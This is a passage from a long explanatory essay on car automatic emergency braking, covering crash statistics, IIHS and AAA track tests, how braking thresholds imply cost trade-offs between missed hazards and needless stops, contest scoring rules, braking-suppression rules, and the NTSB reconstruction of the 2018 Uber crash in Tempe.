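The 27 percent average hides a large difference between day and night. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, point out that the IIHS research found no benefit at night on unlit roads. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in darkness, so the system appears to help least in conditions where many pedestrians die.

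PARTS did not find that lighting made a difference to pedestrian AEB, but it could easily have missed a real difference between day and night. It used a strict statistical test and had only about 17,000 pedestrian and cyclist crashes to analyze, compared with more than 580,000 rear-end crashes.

### Why the remaining crashes are not a miss rate

A 49 percent reduction in rear-end crashes does not mean that AEB misses 51 percent of hazards. The PARTS data include 115,223 cars with AEB that hit the vehicle ahead, but they do not record whether the system was on, whether it braked, or whether the driver overrode it. In some of these crashes, another vehicle may have cut in too close for any system to stop in time.

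Avoided crashes are also hard to attribute to AEB. Every car with AEB in the study had a collision warning as well, so some drivers may have avoided a crash by responding to the warning before the car braked. Crash records also omit cases where the system failed to react but an attentive driver stopped the car.

The 49 percent reduction in crashes could come from a system that stops the car in 49 of every 100 emergencies and does nothing in the other 51, or from one that brakes in all 100 but only slows the car in 51. PARTS can't distinguish these cases directly, because it can't separate prevented crashes from milder ones. But if AEB had slowed the car substantially in nearly every remaining crash, serious crashes should have fallen by more than 49 percent, and they fell by only 42 percent. AEB therefore probably did little or nothing in many of the serious crashes that remain. PARTS suggests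 that high speed and impaired drivers may explain the smaller reduction in serious crashes.

### Track tests at higher speeds

Track tests can show whether and when a car braked, because the testers know that a collision is about to happen. IIHS dropped its 12 and 25 mph AEB test at the end of 2022, when every car it tested was earning the top rating. The replacement test uses speeds of 31, 37 and 43 mph (50, 60 and 70 km/h), with a car, a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets.

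Ratings improved quickly after the new test appeared. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating, compared with three of the first ten small SUVs in April 2024. Every system with a good rating stopped before the car target in all trials. The improvement may reflect better systems overall or tuning for the test, and the different mix of vehicles may also explain part of it.

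The systems did worse with motorcycles. In tests at 43 mph, all the cars with systems rated acceptable hit the motorcycle target, some while still travelling at more than 25 mph. Those with systems rated poor hit it even in tests at 31 mph when it was in the centre of the lane, and some barely slowed down.

An earlier IIHS study, described in *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention*, found a similar weakness in five vehicles that had earned the top rating in the old test. They warned the driver in about nine of ten trials with a car target, but much less often with a motorcycle or certain large vehicles. David Kidd of IIHS explains that motorcycles are harder for cameras and radar to identify because they are small and narrow. Large trucks should be easier to detect, but the software seems to handle their dimensions poorly.

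These targets matter because the vehicle in front was a motorcycle or a medium or heavy truck in more than 40 percent of fatal rear-end crashes, but only a small share of nonfatal ones, according to IIHS. The current test provides little information about braking for trucks, because IIHS tests only the warning with the semitrailer, and the test driver steers out of the lane to avoid a crash. The targets are also stationary, so the results don't show how the cars would respond to a vehicle that brakes suddenly.

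The US government runs its own tests at higher speeds. In November 2026, NHTSA reported in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that, in preliminary tests, model-year 2025 vehicles had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency gave this as a reason for proposing to delay the US standard. The announcement includes no failure rates or results for individual models.

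NHTSA's statement is compatible with the good IIHS ratings. The US standard requires cars to avoid contact at speeds up to 62 mph, and a car needs about twice as much distance to brake from that speed as from 43 mph. A system that passes every IIHS trial with a car target could still brake too late at the higher speed.

### Pedestrians in the dark

IIHS introduced a night-time pedestrian test in 2022. Of the first 23 vehicles tested, four earned the top rating and more than half earned only a basic rating or no credit (IIHS, *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022).

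More recent tests by the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, show both progress and large differences between cars. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), AAA drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin that crossed the road at walking speed, with low-beam headlights and no street lighting. It ran each test five times. It also dressed the mannequin in a high-visibility shirt and trousers like those road workers wear.

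| Car | Ordinary clothing at night | High-visibility clothing at night |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 avoided, 1 braked but hit, 2 no braking | 5 no braking |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 avoided | 5 avoided |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 avoided, 3 braked but hit, 1 no braking | 3 avoided, 2 braked but hit |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 avoided, 1 braked but hit | 5 avoided |

With ordinary clothing, the cars avoided the mannequin in 12 of 20 runs. In 2019, earlier versions of the same models had failed to brake and hit it in every night-time run. In the eight collisions in the new tests, the car slowed too little five times and did not brake three times. Five runs per car are too few to establish reliability, because a system that failed 45 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all five.

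The Malibu braked later at night than by day. By day, it began braking an average of 0.95 seconds before it would have hit the mannequin, and it avoided the mannequin every time. At night, the average was 0.71 seconds in the four runs in which it braked. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs about 6.3 metres to stop once its brakes reach full force, and in two of those runs the Malibu began braking only 7 metres away.

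Late braking doesn't explain every collision. In one night-time run, the Malibu began to brake 8.8 metres away but hit the mannequin at 35 km/h. In another, it began at almost the same distance and stopped in time. Its deceleration peaked at 0.69 g in the first run and 1.03 g in the second. AAA doesn't explain the difference, but the software may have briefly lost track of the mannequin after braking began.

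The Tesla hit the mannequin twice in daylight despite detecting a threat. In all five runs with ordinary clothing, it warned the driver more than two seconds before impact but never applied its emergency brakes. The test driver released the accelerator after the warning, as the procedure required, and the electric motor slowed the car gently. The mannequin cleared the car by 14 to 22 centimetres in three runs and was hit at about 26 km/h in the other two. AAA says the motor's braking was enough to avoid impact, which can't be true of the two collisions. The software may have predicted that the mannequin would narrowly clear the car.

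At night the Tesla applied its emergency brakes only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before impact, while the Camry braked 1.2 to 1.4 seconds before. When the mannequin wore ordinary clothing, the Camry avoided it by at least 1.4 metres in every night-time run, while the Tesla's successful runs left less than half a metre. Braking later should prevent some needless stops, because the pedestrian has more time to get out of the way, but it leaves little room for error. AAA did not test pedestrians who stopped at the kerb, so the results don't show whether the Camry's larger margin comes with more false braking.

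### Reflective clothing and street lighting

Kidd and Spivey tested whether more light or more conspicuous clothing would help. In 167 trials, they drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing the road in black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the joints and limbs. Such strips help human drivers recognise a walking person.

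The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2 percent of its trials, the Honda CR-V in 84 percent and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent. The researchers chose difficult conditions and ended some tests early when a car repeatedly failed to respond, so these figures are not miss rates for ordinary driving.

More light helped in some cases. When the mannequin wore black on an unlit road, the Mazda reduced its speed by an average of 30 percent with low beams and 68 percent with high beams. With low beams and street lighting at the level US authorities recommend for crosswalks, the reduction was 84 percent. Too little light therefore probably caused many of its failures with black clothing.

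Neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed for a mannequin wearing reflective strips, even under the brightest street lighting. The Mazda's camera had enough light to detect the same mannequin in plain black clothing, so the strips must have interfered with recognition. Kidd and Spivey suggest the software may have detected separate shapes instead of a complete person.

Two of the three SUVs had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that failed had both. The strips should have little effect on radar. That car's software may have discounted a radar detection because the camera did not recognise a person, which would happen if both sensors had to agree.

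Honda's CR-V and Accord are also the subject of NHTSA's largest investigation of false AEB braking, although the cars in these track tests may have different versions of the system. A system that misses many hazards can also have many false positives, because poor sensing can increase both.

Track tests could also make AEB look better than it is. Testing organisations use standard mannequins, which Kidd and Spivey warn may encourage manufacturers to design software too narrowly. They recommend varying the mannequins' clothing, which would make it harder for software to pass by recognising one familiar shape.

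### Losing a detected vehicle for 0.4 seconds

A system can also lose track of a hazard it has already detected. In the December 2025 simulation from *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average and led to a crash in 27.3 percent of highway runs. No highway runs with normal data ended in a crash. Losing the vehicle also reduced the lowest time to collision from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds.

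By a simple calculation, braking 0.6 seconds later halves the highest closing speed at which the simulated system can prevent a collision. The system brakes when TTC falls below 1.2 seconds. If it brakes at 6 m/s² and the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, the delay lowers that limit from 52 km/h to 26 km/h. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, a car that would otherwise have avoided the collision hits the vehicle ahead with a speed difference of about 35 km/h.

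Crashes were less frequent in stop-and-go traffic because speeds are lower, but the car came within a metre of the vehicle ahead in 34.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.3 percent normally. The timing of a lost detection also matters, because if the software loses a vehicle several seconds before the car needs to brake, it has time to detect that vehicle again.

A designer can reduce this risk by having the software briefly assume that an object it no longer detects is still there and moving as before. But the same rule would make false detections last longer, which could cause needless braking.

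The researchers created the gaps deliberately, so the simulation does not measure how often real systems lose an object this way. Some of the published figures also conflict, because the system reportedly braked at a time to collision below 1.2 seconds in some normal runs, yet the lowest value in any normal run was 1.6 seconds. The delay is a credible cause of collisions, but the 27.3 percent figure is only a rough guide to its effect.

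### Cautious thresholds or limited sensors?

None of these crash studies or track tests separates misses caused by a cautious threshold from those caused by limited sensors. PARTS had no data on how manufacturers calibrated their systems, or on which cars used radar as well as a camera. It lists better technology and better calibration among the possible reasons why newer cars avoid more crashes, but can't determine how much each contributed. Kidd and Spivey conclude that either the hardware is inadequate or the software doesn't handle changes in a pedestrian's appearance well. The track tests record when a car warns and brakes, but not the scores its software gave the pedestrian.

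A manufacturer could separate the two causes by replaying recordings of missed hazards with a lower threshold. If the software then brakes in time, the original threshold caused the miss. If the hazard produces no usable detection at any threshold, the sensors or the neural network caused the miss. The manufacturer would also have to replay recordings of ordinary driving to count the needless stops the lower threshold adds.

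A similar comparison used the simulated contest entry described earlier, but varied the rules applied after detection instead of the confidence threshold. The deployed setting failed to brake at least a second before impact in 12 of 41 collisions, and the loosest setting failed in five. If the loosest setting braked in time in every collision where the deployed one did, cautious rules caused seven of the 12 late or missing responses. Braking in time in those seven would have doubled the number of harmless runs with needless braking, and no tested setting would have braked in time in all of the other five.

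## What does a threshold say a missed hazard is worth?

A designer has to decide how likely a collision must be before the car brakes, and the answer depends on how bad each error is. Let *C*_miss be the harm of failing to brake for a real collision, *C*_false the harm of a needless stop, and *p* the probability that a collision is coming. If the car doesn't brake, the expected harm is *p* × *C*_miss. If it does, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. Braking is the better choice when the first figure is larger, which happens when

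*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. Just above that threshold, almost every stop would be needless, but braking would still be the right choice at that ratio. The formula assumes braking prevents the crash. If braking would only soften the impact, *C*_miss is the harm it would remove.

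### The best possible alarm

Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, use the same rule to decide when a system should raise an alarm, either a warning or a command to brake. They assign no penalty to correct decisions and a separate fixed penalty to each type of error. To estimate the probability of a collision, they simulate many possible movements of two vehicles and calculate the share that end in contact. With 20,000 samples the estimate is nearly exact, so the remaining errors come from uncertainty about what the vehicles will do.

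One of their scenarios is a left turn across another vehicle's path. They ran 1,000 simulated encounters for collisions up to 1 second ahead and another 1,000 for collisions up to 2.5 seconds ahead.

| A miss is as bad as | Alarm above | Collisions missed, 1 s ahead | False alarms in harmless encounters, 1 s ahead | Collisions missed, 2.5 s ahead | False alarms in harmless encounters, 2.5 s ahead |
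|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% | 56% | 3% | 87% | 1% |
| 10 false alarms | 9.1% | 14% | 7% | 22% | 17% |
| 100 false alarms | 1.0% | 2% | 19% | 2% | 56% |

For someone who thinks a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the best available alarm misses 87 percent of collisions. For someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad, the alarm misses about 2 percent at either prediction range, but it gives three times as many false alarms when predicting 2.5 seconds ahead as it does at the shorter range. These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, because Motro and colleagues set up every encounter so that the vehicles would pass close to each other or collide.

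A low threshold also requires very accurate estimates of small probabilities. If the estimate is never wrong by more than *e*, the extra expected harm per decision is at most *e* × (*C*_false + *C*_miss). If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop and the error is one percentage point, that limit is about the harm of 10 needless stops per decision. Braking every time would do no more harm than one needless stop per decision, so the limit is useless at that accuracy.

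One method in the simulations, a shortcut similar to TTC, checked only whether the vehicles would collide if each followed its expected path. In the left turn with 1 second of notice, this shortcut added almost nothing to the expected loss when a miss and a false alarm counted equally. When a miss counted 100 times as much, it added the equivalent of 1.76 false alarms per encounter, about seven times the total expected loss of the best alarm.

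### Working back from a setting

The formula also works in reverse. If a system brakes when the probability of a crash exceeds *p*, its threshold implies that one missed crash is as harmful as (1 − *p*)/*p* needless stops. Medical researchers use the same calculation. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

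If a system brakes only when it estimates at least a 99 percent chance of a collision, its threshold implies that a missed crash is 1/99 as bad as a needless stop. Hardly anyone would defend that weighting, but a designer could choose the threshold without believing it.

The score may not be a calibrated probability of collision. If it were, then, for example, 20 percent of the situations that score 20 percent would end in a collision. Most detectors only score how strongly an image resembles a car or a person, so a parked car can score 99 percent without being in the way. The golf cart's threshold of 2.5 percent is a density of edges, so converting it to a cost ratio of 39 would be meaningless.

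A designer can instead compare the errors at neighbouring settings. Lowering the golf cart's threshold to 1 percent would have added 63 false detections to avoid one missed obstacle. Raising it to 8 percent would have avoided two false detections for each extra obstacle missed. The deployed threshold is therefore the best of the six tested if a missed obstacle is between 2 and 63 times as bad as a false detection.

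That range applies only to a sample in which half the patches contained obstacles. If one patch in a hundred did, each missed obstacle would have to be weighed against about 99 times as many false detections, and the range would become roughly 200 to 6,300. The threshold and error rates would be the same, so calculating an implied cost ratio requires knowing the base rate of obstacles.

The system can also decide again a moment later. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the kerb three seconds ahead of the car, with a 5 percent chance of stepping out. Even if a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car can safely wait while it still has room to stop, because the pedestrian will soon either stop or step into the road. Requiring near certainty before braking at this stage adds little risk. We can infer how much worse a crash is considered than a needless stop only from the threshold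 used at the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash. Motro and colleagues made one decision per encounter, and they note that a real system would repeat the check and could also be judged on whether its alarm came too early or too late.

### Counting on the driver

In a car with a driver, a miss by the system doesn't always lead to a crash. If the driver averts a share *d* of the collisions that the system misses, the expected harm of not braking falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *C*_miss, and the threshold becomes

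*C*_false / (*C*_false + (1 − *d*) × *C*_miss).

The table uses a crash that is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop.

| Missed cases the driver averts | Expected harm of a miss, in needless stops | Brake above |
|---|---|---|
| None, or no driver | 1,000 | 1/1,001 (0.1%) |
| 90% | 100 | 1/101 (1.0%) |
| 99% | 10 | 1/11 (9.1%) |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1/2 (50%) |

Two designers who agree about the harm of a crash can therefore choose thresholds that differ by a factor of 91 if one is building a driver-assistance system and the other a driverless car. A company that moves its software from a driver-assistance system to a driverless car without changing the threshold has sharply reduced the weight it gives to a crash. Even with a driver, a 99 percent threshold would make sense, given the same estimates of harm, only if the driver averted all but one in 99,000 of the collisions the system missed.

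The value of *d* should also reflect only the cases in which the system has to decide whether to brake. Suppose drivers avert 99 of every 100 developing collisions, but in 98 of them they brake or steer before the system has to decide. The driver averts one of the two remaining cases, so the correct value of *d* is 50 percent, and the threshold is 0.2 percent instead of 9.1 percent. A designer who used the driver's overall record would set the threshold about 45 times too high, because the cases that reach the system are mostly those in which the driver has already failed to react. The same question of which cases to count arises when a company relies on a safety driver to brake, as Uber did in its self-driving tests.

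A system could also estimate *d* for its current driver. *Learning and Inferring a Driver's Braking Action in Car-Following Scenarios* (2018) proposes that a collision warning should first predict whether the driver is about to brake, and sound only if not. In automatic braking, this would mean a high threshold for a driver whose foot is moving to the brake pedal and a low one for a driver looking at a phone. This would reduce both kinds of error if the prediction is right. If the system wrongly predicts that the driver will brake, it will wait when it should have stopped the car.

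### Ten needless stops for each emergency

Because emergencies are so rare, even a system that hardly ever errs can make more needless stops than justified ones. Suppose that one in every 10 million situations the system evaluates is a real emergency, and that it brakes needlessly in one in a million of the rest. It will make about 10 needless stops for each real emergency, so even if it never misses one, only about 1 in 11 of its stops will be justified.

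If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop and there is no driver, this trade-off is very favorable, since the system prevents harm equal to 1,000 needless stops and causes only 10. If a driver would have averted 99 percent of the crashes anyway, the expected benefit is also equal to 10 needless stops, so the system only breaks even.

A system's threshold can be too low even if the system breaks even on average. The 1 in 11 is an average over all the stops, including some in which a collision was nearly certain. Others must have been less likely than 1 in 11 to be justified, and with this driver those stops do more harm than good. A higher threshold would remove them and give the system a net benefit.

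These rates also can't be interpreted without defining a situation. If the software makes ten decisions a second and each one counts, a false-positive rate of one in a million means a needless stop every 28 hours of driving, and drivers would probably reject the system. If a situation is an encounter with another road user, and there are 100 of those an hour, the same rate means a needless stop every 10,000 hours, and drivers would probably never notice the fault.

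### How a contest put a price on braking

*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (November 2026) explains in unusual detail how the braking rules were chosen for the simulated contest entry described earlier. The contest, NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), compares self-driving programs in scenes where each program's decisions affect what happens next. Under the scoring rules described in the paper, a run scores zero if the car causes a front or side collision, leaves the road or strays more than 4 metres from the recorded path. Otherwise the score depends on distance, with full marks for covering 80 percent of the original drive. If another vehicle hits the car from behind, the car keeps the marks it has earned for distance but can't earn any more.

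Under these rules, a needless stop loses no points as long as nobody hits the car and the car still covers enough distance. A program designed only to maximize points should brake at the slightest sign of a hazard until the delays begin to lower its score.

Over two rounds of the same 150 scenes, emergency braking raised the entry's mean score from 0.517 to 0.599 and cut the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 34 to 11. But the number of scenes in which another vehicle rear-ended the car rose from 15 to an average of 24. The report acknowledges that the scoring rewards this trade-off and that causing rear-end crashes would be a severe hazard on real roads.

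In the published results with emergency braking, a run that ended in a hit from behind lost about 0.3 points on average, compared with a full point for an at-fault collision. The scoring therefore made one front or side collision as bad as about three rear-end ones. This ratio comes from the lost distance, not from how badly anyone would be hurt. If a hit from behind had also scored zero, the gain from emergency braking would have shrunk from 0.082 to about 0.035. Emergency braking still reduced the total number of scenes with a collision, from an average of 49 to 35.

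There is a good reason to excuse the car in front, however, because the other vehicles in the simulator replay their recorded movements and can't react, as Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lao Siji*, an account of the entry that came third. A following driver who would have braked in reality keeps going, so the simulator produces too many rear-end crashes. Other tests also excuse the car in front. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), for example, counts contact from behind against the car only if it is reversing. This rule is a reasonable way to assign fault, but an engineer who tunes a brake to it will give too little weight to the car behind.

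The designers compared nine settings on replays of 41 frontal collisions and 62 harmless runs because their early version had braked in most of the harmless runs they sampled. The last column below, calculated from their counts, shows how many times worse than a needless stop a miss must be for each setting to have the lowest total harm of the nine. The calculation treats every late or missing response as a miss and every harmless run with braking as one needless stop.

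| Setting | Late or missed (of 41) | Harmless runs with braking (of 62) | Best of the nine if a miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor 1.6 m to each side, full width of detected vehicles | 5 | 38 | more than 7 needless stops |
| Corridor 1.45 m, vehicle edges trimmed by 15% | 7 | 24 | 1.4 to 7 |
| Corridor 1.3 m, edges trimmed by 30%, brakes if more than 3 m/s² is needed (deployed) | 12 | 19 | never |
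| As deployed, but brakes if more than 4 m/s² is needed | 12 | 17 | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| As the row above, with a smaller safety gap | 17 | 15 | less than 0.4 |

A scoring rule becomes a specification when it determines which row a team should choose. The first row is the best choice if needless braking carries no penalty, and the fourth is best if it is penalized as heavily as a collision. The designers narrowed the corridor to reduce false braking, moving well down the table from their early version, although the scoring gave them little reason to. They didn't publish driving tests of the looser settings, so it isn't clear whether those would have scored more points.

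Gao and colleagues responded to the same rules differently. They trained their program to steer better but never to slow down. Where it lagged without reason, they trained it to go faster, partly because the contest penalises slow driving. A separate rule kept the car a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. Without that rule, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 to 76 of 433 scenes. In 31 of the 35 remaining front collisions for which the human driver's timing was known, the car was further along the route than the human had been, typically by two seconds. Gao and colleagues suggest that their speed rules may have contributed. Penalising slow driving can therefore lead to missed hazards, much as allowing braking without a penalty can lead to needless stops.

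A benchmark can penalise needless braking directly. NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, gives marks for comfort, keeping a safe TTC and avoiding at-fault collisions, according to *FPD-Drive* (2026). In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) measured collisions and lost speed separately. They trained a driving program on safe responses to road users who emerge from behind other vehicles. In new scenes where the car could still avoid the hazard after it appeared, the collision rate fell by 54.8 percentage points. When they removed the hazard, the program covered 12.7 metres less in 8 seconds than before training, which is about 6 km/h slower. A designer can use both figures to decide whether the fewer collisions justify the slower driving.

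### Does every setting contain a judgement?

Whatever its designers had in mind, a threshold has the same consequences as a deliberate decision about how many needless stops a life is worth. A car with the fifth setting in the table will make fewer needless stops than one with the first, but it will hit more of the things in front of it. The manufacturer's customers and everyone else on the road live with that trade-off even if the manufacturer never discussed it.

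The inference is much weaker as a claim about what designers believe. No cost ratio makes the deployed contest setting the best choice, because the setting below it responded in time to just as many collisions and braked in two fewer harmless runs. The designers may have overlooked this or preferred a system that starts braking a little sooner, and we can't infer from either explanation how much they valued preventing a crash.

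The implied harm of a miss relative to a needless stop also depends on where the car drives. In the contest scenes, the fourth setting is best if a miss is as bad as 0.4 to 1.4 needless stops. If only one run in 10,000 would have ended in a frontal collision, the same setting would be best if a miss were as bad as about 2,600 to 9,300 needless stops. A reader could therefore infer either indifference to crashes or great concern about them from the same software.

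Many engineers set a limit on one error, such as one needless stop per 200,000 km, and then reduce the other as far as they can, without weighing the two against each other. If the company later fits a better camera and keeps the same limit, the number of needless stops it accepts to prevent one more crash will change, even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad each error is.

An implied cost ratio is therefore best used to question a setting. A manufacturer whose threshold appears to imply that a pedestrian's life is worth 10 needless stops may have a good justification, such as that drivers avert most of the crashes its system misses, but it would have to show this. Outsiders can rarely do this calculation because it requires collision probabilities at the last moment to brake, the base rate, and how well drivers do in the same situations. A manufacturer that records its cars'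 braking decisions could estimate all three.

### Different people bear the harm

Adding together the harms of false positives and false negatives in AEB hides who bears them. A needless stop jolts the occupants, and the driver behind may crash into them, while a miss may kill a pedestrian. By contrast, a man deciding whether to have a biopsy will suffer from either error himself.

Whose harm a manufacturer counts can change the threshold as much as how far it trusts the driver. Suppose hitting a pedestrian does as much harm as 1,000 needless stops, with 990 parts of that harm falling on the pedestrian and 10 on the people in the car. A manufacturer that counts everyone's harm should set the car to brake when the probability that the hazard is real exceeds 1 in 1,001. One that counts only its customers' harm should set the threshold at 1 in 11. A manufacturer that counts everyone's harm but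 trusts the driver to avert 99 percent of the crashes the system misses would also choose 1 in 11, so you couldn't tell from the setting alone whether a manufacturer trusted drivers or ignored pedestrians.

This is a serious objection to using a single ratio, but the calculation is still useful. A designer can calculate the harm to each group separately and then state how much weight each one gets. Pedestrians have the strongest claim to be counted, because they didn't buy the car and had no say in its settings.

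### Blame for acting and for failing to act

A manufacturer may also fear blame more than harm. If its car brakes for nothing and causes a crash, the system is at fault, whereas the driver shares the fault if the car fails to brake for a pedestrian.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people assign blame in hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. In some, a human was driving correctly and an automated backup swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the human failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. In one experiment, participants rated the blame and responsibility of the machine and its maker at about 78 on average for the wrongful swerve, but only 49 for the failure to step in. When a fully automated car with no human driver failed to avoid the pedestrian, the average rating was 76.

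These results support the idea that a manufacturer has less to fear from a miss than from a harmful intervention when a human is driving. But the study's intervention was a fatal swerve, which is far worse than a needless stop. False braking may also attract less blame than the study suggests, because the driver behind is usually the first to be blamed for a rear-end collision.

A bias of this size would matter less than the assumption about the driver. If a manufacturer discounted missed crashes in proportion to the two ratings, a cost ratio of 1,000 would fall to about 630, and the threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.16 percent. Lawsuits could have a much larger effect if courts hardly ever held manufacturers responsible for misses. A company might choose a high threshold because of how blame is assigned, but that doesn't show the threshold is good for road users. Awad and colleagues conclude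 that juries could fail to regulate cars with shared control properly, and that federal rules may be necessary.

### When comfort affects safety

The last objection is that a needless stop can lead to deaths later if it makes the driver switch AEB off. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* includes this in its estimate of lives saved. It multiplies the largest possible benefit by the share of vehicles that have the system and by the share of users who leave it on. A system that prevents 90 percent of one type of crash when on, but stays on in only 80 percent of cars, prevents 72 percent of those crashes. A less sensitive system that prevents 80 percent when on, and stays on in 95 percent of cars, prevents 76 percent, so it saves more people despite missing more hazards.

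A designer can count the risk that a driver will switch AEB off as part of the harm of a needless stop. Suppose that AEB would prevent a serious crash in one car in 100 over the rest of the car's life, and that such a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Switching AEB off for good is then as bad, on average, as 10 needless stops. If one needless stop in 1,000 makes a driver do this, the average harm of a needless stop rises by 1 percent. If one in ten does, the harm doubles, and the threshold for braking nearly doubles, from a 0.1 to a 0.2 percent chance of a serious crash.

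Comfort can therefore justify a higher threshold, but how much higher depends on how many drivers switch the system off because of false braking, which complaint counts don't measure. This argument for tolerating more misses doesn't apply to a self-driving car without such a switch, although passengers who dislike the braking could still stop using the service.

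## What happens when software is told to hold back its braking?

Besides raising a threshold, a designer can avoid needless stops by adding a rule that keeps the car from braking in certain conditions, however strong the evidence of danger. Some of these rules discard sensor data before the software can identify a hazard. Others, known as action suppression, withhold or delay braking after the software has identified one. Both kinds apply to every situation that meets their conditions, including real emergencies.

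### Four rules and the hazards they can hide

The crudest rule is to ignore radar returns from stationary objects. When a car is travelling at 65 mph, its radar measures a bridge, a road sign and a stopped car all approaching at 65 mph, and the software subtracts the car's own speed to work out that all three are stationary. A system that braked for every strong stationary echo would stop constantly. Software that ignores objects it has never detected moving can still track a car that slows to a stop ahead. But it will miss a car that was already stationary when it came into range, such as a broken-down car that appears when the vehicle in front changes lanes. A designer can let the system brake for stationary objects that the camera also recognises, but it then depends on the camera, even in the dark.

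The US National Transportation Safety Board describes two fatal crashes into stationary cars. On Interstate 10 in San Antonio, a Ford hit a Honda stopped in its lane, and the Honda's driver died. On Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars, and both of their drivers died. Neither Ford recorded any braking or steering, by the driver or the system, just before impact. Software that filtered out stationary objects would explain the lack of automatic braking, but so would a camera that recognised the cars too late. The crashes show that stationary cars can be a deadly hazard, but they don't prove that filtering was why the system failed to brake.

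An upper speed limit on automatic braking prevents false stops at the speeds where they are most dangerous. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that City Safety, the AEB system in the 2017 Volvo XC90, could brake for pedestrians at up to 43 mph and reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. The limit on speed reduction makes a false positive less harmful, because the driver behind has less speed to lose. But it also means that a car travelling at 43 mph could still hit a pedestrian at 15 mph. Above 43 mph, the system might not brake for a pedestrian at all, even if its sensors work as well as they do at lower speeds.

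AEB often withholds or cancels braking when the driver presses the accelerator or steers sharply. Without this rule, the system could brake in the middle of an overtaking manoeuvre or prevent a driver from accelerating out of danger. But the software measures pedal and steering inputs, not the driver's intention, so a driver who hits the wrong pedal in a panic cancels the braking just as one who has seen that the road is clear does. So does a driver who has learned to press the accelerator at an overpass that triggers false braking.

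The remaining rule makes the system wait for confirmation. Persistence rules do this by requiring several consecutive detections before the software accepts an object. Uber, the ride-hailing company, added a further wait in its self-driving test cars, after the software had concluded that a collision was imminent. The NTSB's investigation of a fatal crash in 2018 documented the possible consequences of that wait in unusual detail.

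### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crosswalk at that point. NTSB used the car's own data to reconstruct what the software did:

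| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Along the next lane, or stationary | None |
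| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppression ends, alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Safety driver steers, which switches the system off |

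The vehicle slowed slightly in the last two seconds before impact, at first only as a routine step before a right turn ahead. The safety driver did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg when she was still about 107 metres away, which left plenty of room to stop, but the software failed to predict that she would keep walking. It based each prediction on the usual goal of that type of object and on the object's previous positions. For example, it would normally predict that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever the classification changed, however, the software discarded the previous positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

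None of the software's classifications of the pedestrian led it to predict her path correctly. It assigned unknown objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle, it expected her to follow her lane. It could have predicted the crossing from her measured movement only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. It also wasn't designed to expect that people might cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

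### One second without braking

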